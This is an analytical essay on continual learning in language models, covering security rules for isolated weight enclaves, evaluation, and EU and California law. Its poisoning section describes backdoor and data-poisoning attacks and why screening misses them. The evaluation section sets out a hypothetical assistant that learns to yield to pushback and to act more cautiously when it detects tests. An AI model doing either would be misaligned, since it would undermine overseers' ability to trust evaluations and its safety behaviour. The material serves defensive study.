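Private adapters would let a model learn things that its developer can't share between customers. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of the start-up Engram, want to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model has as much knowledge of the company as someone who has worked there for several years.

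Most of the difficulty is in serving these models cheaply. A server normally uses one copy of the weights to answer many people at once, and the 2026 essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that private weights disrupt this sharing. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight. A thousand customers, each with a full copy, would need 16 TB, while a thousand adapters, each 0.4% of the model's size, would need 64 GB. Small adapters are therefore practical where separate models are not, but they can also hold less. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change recipes but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

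A developer can train private adapters overnight on a separate machine or right after each answer on the serving machine, though the second option takes a lot of memory. Either way, each adapter works only with the model it was trained for. When the developer replaces that model, which now happens every few months, it has to retrain every adapter or lose what the adapters learned from customers.

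### Parts of a model that learn at different speeds

Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google have proposed building continual learning into the model's design. Their Titans architecture puts a small memory module beside a larger core. When an input is surprising, meaning that the module predicts it badly, the module slightly changes its own weights while the core stays frozen.

Their later proposal, Nested Learning, divides the model into blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks take in new information immediately, while the slow ones change rarely and so preserve what the model has already learned.

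*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced some of the frozen layers of a Llama 3 model with such blocks and trained it further. The model then had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few written sources, one after the other. Learning the second language from the prompt ruined an ordinary model's performance on the first. A version with three update rates scored nearly as well as it did when it learned one language alone.

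This is a good result on the central problem, but the models are small. The largest that the researchers trained from scratch on the new design, Hope, had 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was no breakthrough and probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Behrouz also doubted that it would be enough. In October 2026, he and Vahab Mirrokni proposed adding a "sleep" phase in which a model absorbs new facts with less forgetting (Google Research, *The sleep framework*).

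This design would be the hardest to reconcile with isolating a final training stage, because the weights change while the model is answering. Every serving machine would need writable weights. In Titans, only the memory module's weights change during a session, but in Hope almost all of the weights can. If the operator discards the changes afterwards, each new session starts from the same fixed file. If the operator saves them, the model's final training happens on the serving machines and continues for as long as people use it.

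### Keeping notes instead of changing weights

In the last type of proposal, the developer freezes the model's weights at release and gives the model a searchable store of text where it can record what it learns. Simple versions include chatbots' memory features and the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of each session.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much such a store can add on 97 simulated banking tasks. In each, an agent talks to a customer played by another model and makes changes to a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state. It gets no rules in advance and has to search about 700 policy documents to find them. Each agent attempted every task four times, under up to three conditions:

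- With no memory, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one attempt to the next.
- With a verdict, it learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and could write a rule for next time.
- With a correction, it also received the verified sequence of actions after each failure.

The rules took the form "when this situation arises, do that". The agent could save them only after the conversation ended, so that it wouldn't record a mistake it was confident about while still working.

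Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts with no memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, succeeded in 24.8% with no memory and 39.7% with corrections. The researchers did not test it with verdicts alone. With corrections, Sonnet solved 48 of the 97 tasks on the fourth attempt, up from 26 on the first.

These are large gains for a method that doesn't change the weights, but the agents were repeating the same tasks, and the corrections contained the answers. Even after receiving the verified solution each time it failed, Mistral solved only 23 tasks on its fourth attempt. It also applied its rules unreliably. After solving a task with the help of corrections, it failed the same task on the next attempt 35% of the time. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition once.

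The first attempts are a better test of general learning. By late in the first round, the store held rules from most of the other tasks, yet both models did about as well on that round as they had without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own decisive rule. The agents got better at situations they had seen before, but the experiment gives no evidence that they got better at banking tasks in general.

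Li and colleagues found something similar when they compared their adapters with existing memory systems. All four memory systems scored below the unmodified model on new requests, with averages of 43.0 to 47.5 for Qwen3-8B against 49.2 for the model alone. Small models may be especially bad at ignoring irrelevant notes, so frontier models might get better results. But together the two studies suggest that notes work best when the same situation comes up again.

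One clear advantage of notes over adapters is that a different model can read them. Tablan and colleagues gave Sonnet and Mistral each other's stored rules. Mistral succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet's rules, a higher rate than Sonnet achieved without memory. Sonnet also improved, to 31.4%, when it used rules from Mistral, a much weaker model. An organisation could therefore keep its notes when the developer replaces the model.

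This is the easiest kind of continual learning to combine with an isolated final stage, because training ends before release and the serving machines only need to read the weights. The notes also need protection, because they can contain much of what makes the system useful to a particular organisation, and an attacker who can write to the note store could change the system's behaviour without touching the weights.

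### The predictions and what has shipped

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to general AI and that nobody would overcome it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

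A third group thinks the question matters less than it seems. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that scaling up current systems would be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the weaker claim that language models would transform the world even without continual learning. Transformer reported all these views in early 2026.

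With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong if he meant that products would learn by changing their weights. On October 27, Google Research still described deployed language models as "largely static". Anthropic's rule against changing a model under an existing name would also forbid updating its weights from live use. OpenAI has trained on user feedback, but in the known cases it shipped the results as dated releases.

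The clearest exception is Cursor's live training of Tab and Composer, but neither was a frontier model. Grok 4.20 reportedly learns weekly, which would be a stronger case, but the report doesn't establish that the model's weights changed. A laboratory may also be testing such a system internally without announcing it.

Douglas did not say what would count as "satisfying", so a defender could argue that memory features fulfil the prediction instead. That standard would be too easy to meet, since Claude could already store information about its users when Transformer reported the prediction, and no one at the time considered the problem solved. A fairer test would be whether an agent that has worked at a company for six months is much better at the job than a fresh copy with the same documents. None of the experiments above comes close to showing such an advantage.

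Patel's doubts have held up better so far, although eighteen months is a short test of a forecast about the next few years. Lambert's claim is harder to judge. The results on new tasks count against the idea that current memory systems learn as people do, but those studies didn't test the largest models of late 2026, and better models may write and use notes more skilfully. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a reason to expect a limit to what notes can do. Information in a prompt probably lets a model recombine concepts it already has, while a change to the weights could give it new ones.

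Frequent releases make that limit less pressing. A developer that releases a new model every six to twelve weeks can collect what users have taught the old one, train on it in a single batch and test the result before anyone depends on it. Notes then have to cover only the weeks between releases. For lessons that customers are willing to share, this gives a developer much of the benefit of continual learning without changing a model while people are using it.

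## What must cross an isolation boundary at each update?

At each update, training data and code must enter the isolated site, and a full copy of the weights must leave it if the serving machines are elsewhere. Under the strictest published rules, a developer could do this every three months but hardly every five hours. Keeping the serving machines inside the site removes the need to send weights out, but it doesn't make the incoming data safe, and current screening methods can't reliably catch a skilled attacker's contributions.

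### The rules for a Weight Enclave

The most detailed rules are in the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as draft 0.1 in March 2026. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The SL5 Task Force wants American laboratories to be able to activate this level of protection within three to six months of deciding to (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

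The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, when a model may be worth more to the company in-house than as a product.

The whole development network is air-gapped. Within it, smaller subnetworks called Weight Enclaves connect to the rest only through a controlled interface. They hold the models that the developer has designated as capable enough to need SL5, along with every system that works directly on those models' weights. Training, fine-tuning, inference and research into how a model works internally therefore all belong in Weight Enclaves. A machine that trains the model and one that answers questions with it both hold the weights, so a thief could take them from either.

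This differs from isolating a final training stage. A developer that trained a model behind an air gap and then served it from ordinary machines would violate the standard at release, unless it had decided the model no longer needed SL5.

Six of the rules affect updates.

| What the rule covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Data from outside | Hold it in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening |
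| Data that the screening flags | Quarantine it, and have people review all of it or a sample |
| Code that runs in an enclave | Test it and sign it cryptographically first, with no interactive programming inside |
| Sensitive operations, especially on weights or their encryption keys | Get approval from two people, including a custodian with the highest clearance if weights are involved |
| Location | Keep each enclave in one facility, with no direct network link to another enclave |
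| Outgoing data | Limit its speed with hardware, and carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media |

A cryptographic signature lets a chip check that it is running exactly the code the developer approved. The developer chooses which operations need two approvals.

The speed limit is the most important rule for sending weights out. It works even if nobody notices a theft, but only if the model is much larger than anything that has to leave the enclave legitimately. Thiergart and colleagues leave the developer to choose the limit based on the model's size and the expected attacker, and they list the right threshold as an open question. The limit doesn't apply to incoming data.

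### How fast is fast enough?

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, so that a complete copy is 1 TB, and the developer wants a theft over the network to take at least a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the cap must be

1,000,000,000,000 bytes / 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 32 kB per second.

A quarterly refresh sent over the same link would need about 127 kB per second, or four times the cap. Cursor's five-hour cycle would need

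1,000,000,000,000 bytes / 18,000 seconds ≈ 56 MB per second,

which is about 1,750 times the cap. Even that is a minimum, because it gives the transfer the entire five hours and leaves no time for training or testing.

Raising the hardware cap wouldn't solve this, because the cap applies equally to authorised and stolen copies. A link fast enough to deliver a new model every five hours would also let a thief who controlled it take the model in five hours.

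Sending only the changes makes the transfer smaller. In Fireworks AI's example, the difference between two successive checkpoints was about 2% of the size of a complete copy, and the adapter in the earlier example was 0.4%.

| What the developer sends | Size | Time at 32 kB per second |
|---|---|---|
| A complete copy | 1 TB | 1 year |
| Changes amounting to 2% of the weights | 20 GB | 7.3 days |
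| An adapter of 0.4% | 4 GB | 35 hours |
| The largest file that fits into a five-hour cycle | 0.57 GB | 5 hours |

A very small adapter would fit under the cap. But the server also needs the rest of the model, so the developer must already have put a complete copy of it outside the enclave. The cap would then protect only the newest improvements.

### Following a quarterly refresh

A developer that refreshes a model every three months might want to train on a million conversations between customers and an older, less sensitive model. The conversations come from outside, so they would go to the staging area first. If the screening software flagged 1% of them and a reviewer spent two minutes on each, the review would take about 333 hours, or eight weeks of one person's work, which is a small expense for a frontier developer.

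Code takes longer to change than usual because engineers can't open a session inside the enclave to try out fixes. An engineer who finds a bug in the training software has to fix it elsewhere, test the new version and get it signed. Over a quarter, a developer can probably tolerate the delay.

Reinforcement learning on programming tasks is harder to fit into the rules, whatever the release schedule. The model writes code during a rollout that nobody can have tested and signed beforehand, so the code can't run in the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues put AI-run experiments on confined machines in the wider air-gapped network, where the rules are looser, so the model's commands have to leave the enclave through the capped link.

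Those commands could easily exceed the cap. If 10,000 rollouts are in progress and each sends 100 bytes of commands and code per second, they send 1 MB per second in total, about 32 times the cap in the example. If the developer raised the cap to match, a thief could take the model in under 12 days. The standard suggests moving systems with heavy traffic into the enclave, but it doesn't explain how to do that with machines that run untested code. A developer might have to run fewer tasks at once or accept a higher cap.

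When training ends, the weights have to reach the serving machines. If those machines are in another enclave, staff copy the weights to an encrypted drive, two people approve the transfer, and someone carries the drive there. Four such trips a year are easy to organise and supervise.

The standard provides no way to move the drive to serving machines that are open to the public. The network it describes contains no publicly accessible systems, and a model that needs SL5 can run only in a Weight Enclave.

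### Following a five-hour cycle

Suppose the developer trains in an enclave but tries to copy Cursor's live loop, with customers using each new checkpoint on machines outside it. This setup would break the rule about where the model can run, but the example shows how the other rules would affect the loop.

Cursor collected billions of tokens per cycle. If each cycle brings in 2 billion tokens and a session averages 10,000, there are 200,000 sessions to screen every five hours. If 1% are again flagged and each takes two minutes to review, reviewers would have 67 hours of work per cycle. That would require at least 13 people reviewing around the clock, or about 56 full-time staff. Reviewing a sample, as the standard allows, would require fewer.

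Reviewers also have to be quick. If a session waits a week for a decision, the developer will have replaced the model that produced it more than 30 times, and the session will be too stale to use in the loop.

Errors in the reward would also be harder to correct. In an enclave, engineers would have to test and sign a fix like the one for Composer's broken tool calls before they could use it. Until then, the developer would have to stop the loop or let the model keep learning from the faulty reward.

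Finally, weights would be delivered about 1,750 times a year, or nearly five times a day, and two people would have to approve each delivery. The drives have enough capacity, since a 1 TB drive that arrives within five hours delivers data as fast as a 56 MB per second link. But filling, carrying, checking and loading each drive would delay training, which can't continue until customers have used the new version. If these steps added two hours, a five-hour cycle would take seven.

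Encrypted drives are therefore a good substitute for a network when transfers are large and infrequent. Someone who steals a drive without its key gets nothing useful, and the developer can keep the cap low. Drives can't carry traffic that needs an immediate response, such as users' questions, or synchronise weights every few minutes. They also don't protect the weights once the destination has decrypted them.

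### Keeping the serving machines inside

If the trainer and the serving machines are in the same enclave, the weights never cross the capped link. The developer can send new weights to the servers every five hours or every ten minutes over the site's fast internal network. The factor of 1,750 no longer matters, and a rolling update is no harder to deliver than a quarterly one.

The model's answers must still cross the boundary, but text is tiny compared with weights. At about four bytes per token, a 32 kB per second link carries roughly 8,000 tokens per second, enough to serve 160 people at 50 tokens per second each. If the developer accepted a faster link, over which stealing the weights would take one month instead of a year, it could serve about 1,900 people at once.

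This might be enough for a research department, but it's far too little for a popular product. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce traffic over the link, such as removing the model's reasoning from its responses and combining results before they leave. They also suggest having the protected model send out only a high-level plan, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

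A live loop in such an enclave would have to learn from the developer's own staff and AI agents, since the public has no access. The screening rule would also hinder a public service, because it covers everything from outside that a model might read, including prompts. Customers who expect an answer in a second would have to wait for their prompts to pass through staging. Proposals for inference-only secure facilities deal with public service separately.

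### Training at more than one site

The rule of one facility per enclave would prohibit Cursor's setup for Composer 2, which had the trainer and rollout machines in distant data centres. Even if the trainer sent only 20 GB of changes every ten minutes, it would need 33 MB per second, about 1,000 times the example cap. A developer would have to put all the chips for the run on one site or find a way to train with much less communication.

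Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility, which they call speculative, of distributed reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media. Gradients are the weight adjustments that the training software calculates. The standard doesn't describe how such a run would work.

In one version, each site would train its own copy of the model for a day, and the developer would then combine the results. If a training step takes ten minutes, each copy would go through 144 steps between exchanges, and the copies could diverge. In another version, one site would train and the others would only generate rollouts. By the end of the day, their copies of the model would be up to 144 steps old, while the trainer described in *Motif 3* accepts data at most one step old. If each step took four hours, both figures would fall from 144 to six.

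The authors also leave open whether the rule is necessary. They ask whether several encryption devices in a row could make a long-distance link safe against a state. If so, enclaves might be able to exchange weights over a network. If not, the authors expect the rule to severely limit or prevent training across distant sites.

### Poisoned data

The calculations so far cover weights leaving the isolated environment. A developer that trains on users' text also has to let that text in. Some of those users may deliberately plant harmful training data, an attack called poisoning.

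Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its widely used R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safety restrictions, and Pliny did not need access to DeepSeek's systems to plant it.

Feedback buttons can serve the same purpose. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers, like any other user. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The model chose a false statement about an invented entity over the correct one 5% of the time before the attack and up to 65% of the time afterwards. In a separate test, the trained model wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers to programming questions.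 Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an ordinary check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to state facts in its own words. Even when the attacker supplied half of the 10,000 training examples, only 16% of answers contained the false claim. Hillel and colleagues also built the training data themselves, so they didn't have to get past a real company's checks for suspicious accounts.

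The evidence is mixed on whether many honest users can outweigh a few attackers. In a test with false financial news, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in pretraining. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, that made the models produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text. With only 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.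 When the researchers fine-tuned finished models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share.

Attacks that avoid suspicious text may depend more on the share of the data that is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on short, ordinary-looking answers from another model that had secret instructions to love a particular person, country or religion. The trained models often picked up the same preference. The effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, and most of the experiments used only poisoned data. An attacker who contributes a tiny part of a chatbot's conversations would probably have much less success with this method.

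### Can screening catch it?

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. Four filters that they examined in detail flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. One of these filters was an AI judge that was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked. Having another model rewrite every answer didn't reliably remove the preference either. The experiments didn't include human reviewers or reinforcement learning.

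False alarms are also a problem. An AI judge without inside knowledge of the attack flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, checking every flagged item would take five full-time reviewers for the quarterly refresh in the example and well over 400 for the five-hour cycle.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar trouble with data from many contributors. Its experiment tested three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the poison a filter finds with how often its alarms are correct.

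Screening works much better when the harmful content is easy to see. Filters that failed against Draganov and colleagues' attack caught every example of a more conventional attack that used an unusual trigger word. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, found a similar result with models that update an adapter after each user message. They sent four small open models a series of increasingly harmful requests, with and without the updates. The updates raised the models' rate of compliance with the final request by an average of 13 percentage points, but a standard safety filter flagged every series before that request. The attack also affected only the attacker's own conversation, because the system discarded the adapter at the end. The risk would be greater if a service kept the updates and applied them to all users.

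Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and they ask developers to fund research into better ones. They still require screening, which makes sense because it stops crude attacks. But the standard is meant to withstand attacks by states, which have the resources to develop poisoned data that looks harmless.

Screening user data also doesn't remove poison already in the checkpoint, and later clean training may not remove it either. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this across a full post-training process, including fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, one type of backdoor survived clean post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion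 weights, while another type was much weaker. These models are small by current standards, but the backdoor got stronger as the models got bigger.

### What a developer gains by waiting

Learning from users seems less dangerous when the developer trains in batches, because the developer then has time to select and filter the data and to test the result. This favours quarterly updates over continuous ones.

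Selection limits what any one user can do. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, 200 poisoned ratings came from a single simulated user. If the developer accepted at most ten ratings per account, the attacker would need 20 accounts. That wouldn't stop a state, but the attack would take more work and the developer would have more chances to notice it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping records of where training data came from. With those records, a developer that discovers a bad account can remove everything it contributed.

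The developer can also give user feedback a smaller role in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve chat models in production, built models to predict whether users would press thumbs-up or continue a conversation. These predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, for example when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on the signal could learn flattery. The project instead used the predictions as one of several scores for ranking possible answers before training. An attacker's votes can still affect a ranking, but other scores can outweigh them.

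Waiting to train on new data helps because detectors improve. The standard tells developers to record which version of a detector screened each piece of data so they can rescan it later. In a quarterly refresh, a better detector might remove a poisoned conversation before training starts. In a five-hour loop, the conversation would already have changed the weights, and three months later more than 400 newer versions would have been built on them. The developer could go back to an old checkpoint, but the model would lose everything it had learned since.

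A live loop also gives attackers quick feedback. They can try an attack in the morning, see by evening whether the model has changed, and adjust their next attempt. With quarterly releases, they get about four tries a year, and the developer can test each release before attackers see it.

None of these experiments compared the two schedules under the same attack, so it is unknown how much safer this makes a refresh. Waiting also does little against poison that no detector can recognise by the time training begins.

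## When do evaluators and laws treat a model as finished?

Evaluators treat a model as finished once its developer has frozen a checkpoint for them to test. The main rules in force barely define when a model is finished. In the European Union, a model that its developer later changes still counts as the same model, and the developer must keep assessing its risks for as long as it is in use. In California, a "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but each large developer decides what that phrase means. A reviewed release therefore establishes only when one copy of the weights stopped changing, and the developer can immediately continue training from another copy.

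### Why testing needs a fixed checkpoint

A safety review combines results from many tests. Software runs the model through thousands of questions, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from it, and other staff try to break the filters around it. These results can be combined only if every test used the same weights. If the model changes on Wednesday, Tuesday's result on biological weapons and Thursday's result on hacking come from two different models, and neither model has been through the full set of tests.

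Developers can solve this easily by giving evaluators a frozen copy of a checkpoint and continuing to train the original. Writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2026, Fazl Barez describes the usual sequence in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that other development can continue during an evaluation as long as the evaluators' snapshot stays fixed. A fixed snapshot doesn't guarantee a good test, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it had to withdraw.

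### How an evaluation expires

Barez argues that evaluations lose their validity if a model learns while people are using it. His example is an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Within six months, it could drift in several ways:

- CodeBot talks with security researchers doing legitimate work and gets better at exploiting software flaws, so the test of its hacking ability is out of date.
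- Users who push back against a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason. CodeBot learns to give in more often, without anyone attacking it.
- CodeBot learns to recognise the style of a formal test and behaves more cautiously there than in ordinary use.

A model can lose the refusal behavior it learned in safety training, just as it can lose older skills, because later training changes the same weights.

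Barez worries that a model tested continuously would learn from the tests and get better at passing them. A developer can prevent the model from learning directly from the tests by testing a copy with learning switched off and keeping the transcripts out of the training data. A weaker version of the problem remains if the developer discards every checkpoint that fails and continues from those that pass, because this gradually selects for models that do well on those particular tests.

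The scenarios are plausible, but they are thought experiments. Barez also overstates the contrast because he skips the cases between a frozen model and one that changes without any checks. Cursor's live loop left no time for a long examination, but each cycle still produced a fixed checkpoint that the company could test.

He concedes that "continual learning at scale hasn't arrived for frontier models" and thinks it may be some way off. Eleven months later, there is still no public evidence that it has arrived.

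### Limits on drift

Barez suggests four remedies and calls none of them fully developed. Regulators could require:

- a limit on how far a deployed model may move from the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if it goes further
- detailed logs of what the model learned from use
- a design that separates stable parts, which hold the safety behaviour, from parts that learn
- continuous certification, with regulators watching the model's behaviour in real time

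The first of these would create new end points automatically, but how often depends on how the changes add up. Suppose every update moves the model a distance *d*, and the limit is 100*d* from the tested version. If all the updates push in the same direction, the distance after *n* updates is *nd*, and the model reaches the limit after 100 updates. If they push in unrelated directions, the distance is only about √*n* · *d*, and the model reaches the limit after about 10,000. At 400 updates a year, the model would need a new evaluation every three months in the first case and about every 25 years in the second.

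Someone also has to choose what to measure. The distance between two versions' weights is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to behaviour, since a small change to certain weights might weaken refusals. Comparing the versions' answers to a fixed set of prompts is more informative, but it can miss changes that only appear with other prompts.

Separating a model's stable parts from its changing parts has a similar weakness, because an adapter leaves the main weights unchanged but can still make the model behave very differently. Logs are useful mainly after something has gone wrong, when engineers want to know which data caused it.

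Barez also hopes researchers could check a model's internal mechanisms after each update, for example whether the features that produce refusals are still there. That might be faster than testing thousands of prompts. But current methods for finding such features describe a fixed model, and he says mature tools for tracking them through training don't exist.

### Testing the path instead of the snapshot

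In a 2026 position paper, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that evaluators should instead study the path a system's behaviour may take as it learns. Barez is one of the 13 authors, so the two arguments aren't independent. They write that testing after every change would be ideal but is infeasible for a general-purpose system that adapts often and differently for each user.

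Their method would work roughly as follows:

1. Evaluators run many copies of the system in a sandbox, a controlled test environment. Each copy goes through a long series of interactions, some scripted, some with simulated users, and some that the system chooses itself.
2. The copies learn from these interactions just as they would after release.
3. At intervals, evaluators switch off learning and measure what each copy can do and what it tends to do.
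4. They use the recorded paths to train a monitor, a program that predicts future behaviour from the system's current state and the inputs it is about to receive.
5. After release, the monitor warns the developer if a deployed copy is heading towards dangerous behaviour or becoming hard to predict.

Pacchiardi and colleagues name two obstacles that might prevent this. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose the gap between two nearly identical copies doubles every 10 updates. After 100 updates it is about 1,000 times as large, so an initial measurement error of 0.1% has grown to about 100%, which makes the forecast useless. Measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 100 more updates.

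The other obstacle is that a system might settle into any of several lasting patterns of behaviour, called attractors. One bad run in a sandbox would prove that a bad attractor exists, but no number of good runs can rule out a rare series of inputs that leads to one. An attacker could search for those inputs.

Both obstacles are analogies from the mathematics of dynamical systems. The paper does not measure experimentally how serious they are for language models, and calls this an empirical question. One remedy it suggests, gated adaptation, would stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. The developer would then have to pause and test before learning resumed, which would bring back something like the old end point.

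The paper's definition of continual learning is broader than the one that matters for guarding weights because it includes a chatbot's stored memories, so an evaluator can consider a system unfinished even when its weights are final. It is also narrower, because it excludes new versions that a provider releases. The definition doesn't clearly cover a developer that ships a new checkpoint every day, since each update is a release but the whole series looks like continual learning.

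### In Europe, the same model for life

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after it goes on sale, is part of that lifecycle and does not create a new model. The Commission explains that developers merge, compress and distil models in so many ways that it is hard to say where one model ends. An earlier draft would have let a provider's own modifications create a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

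Under this definition, all of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o count as one model if they shared a pretraining run. Read literally, it would also include later products with new names that OpenAI built on the same base. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model that poses systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's lifecycle, even if the provider keeps the same model. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

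A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

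The Commission expects few modifications to pass this test at present. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge (2025) object that they have seen fine-tuning quickly and materially change a model's capabilities using far less than a third of the original computing power. Their objection seems sound, given the growing importance of post-training.

The more detailed triggers are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Providers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

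Before a model goes on the market, a signatory completes a full risk assessment and prepares a Model Report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined", for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. If the signatory made the change deliberately and plans to release it, it must complete the new assessment before the release.

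For its most capable models, a signatory also sends the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will go on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already accepted. Between full assessments, the signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, defined for example by time or training compute.

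### In California, the developer decides

The trigger in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, is simpler but harder to apply. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each developer with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in its own published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

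The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Small updates therefore add up in determining whether the law applies to a model, but the law doesn't specify whether several small updates can together require a new report.

Deployment here means making the model available to others, not counting evaluators. A large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk for models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A model that it keeps in-house at an isolated site would therefore still fall under a reporting rule.

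Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a change is substantial. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Despite the small change in version number, this was the first model that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, placed in the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity.

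### What the laboratories promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both the company's framework under SB 53 and a public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It contains no test for when a model is "substantially modified", although SB 53 requires the framework to describe one. The closest equivalent is its rule for updating model reports, which OpenAI applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act.

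That rule follows the Code closely, but its wording is looser in places. The Code requires an updated report every six months unless an exception applies, while OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update. One of the Code's exceptions requires that the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that its capabilities have not *materially* changed. A model that had become more willing to help with dangerous requests, but no more capable, would therefore meet OpenAI's condition but not the Code's. OpenAI also writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model. Because OpenAI has signed the Code, the stricter commitment still applies to it.

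Anthropic argued in December 2025 that developers should update system cards, their published safety reports, if they substantially modify a model. The Californian law uses the same undefined phrase. By signing the Code, Google committed to its triggers as well. All three companies also have safety policies with capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These thresholds depend on what the model can do, so any update might cross one, whether or not training has finished.

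### One model, 400 updates

Suppose a company updates its best model 400 times a year. Each update raises the model's score on an important safety-relevant test by 0.05 percentage points, so the score rises by 20 points over the year. The company considers a rise of 5 points material.

No single update will look material. If the test has 1,000 questions and the model gets half of them right, the standard error of the score is about 1.6 points, roughly 30 times the effect of one update. But the change from the last reviewed version reaches 5 points at the 100th update, after about 91 days. The timing of a new review therefore depends mostly on which earlier version the company compares the current one with.

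| Standard | When a new review is due |
|---|---|
| An evaluation lasts only until the next update | 400 times a year |
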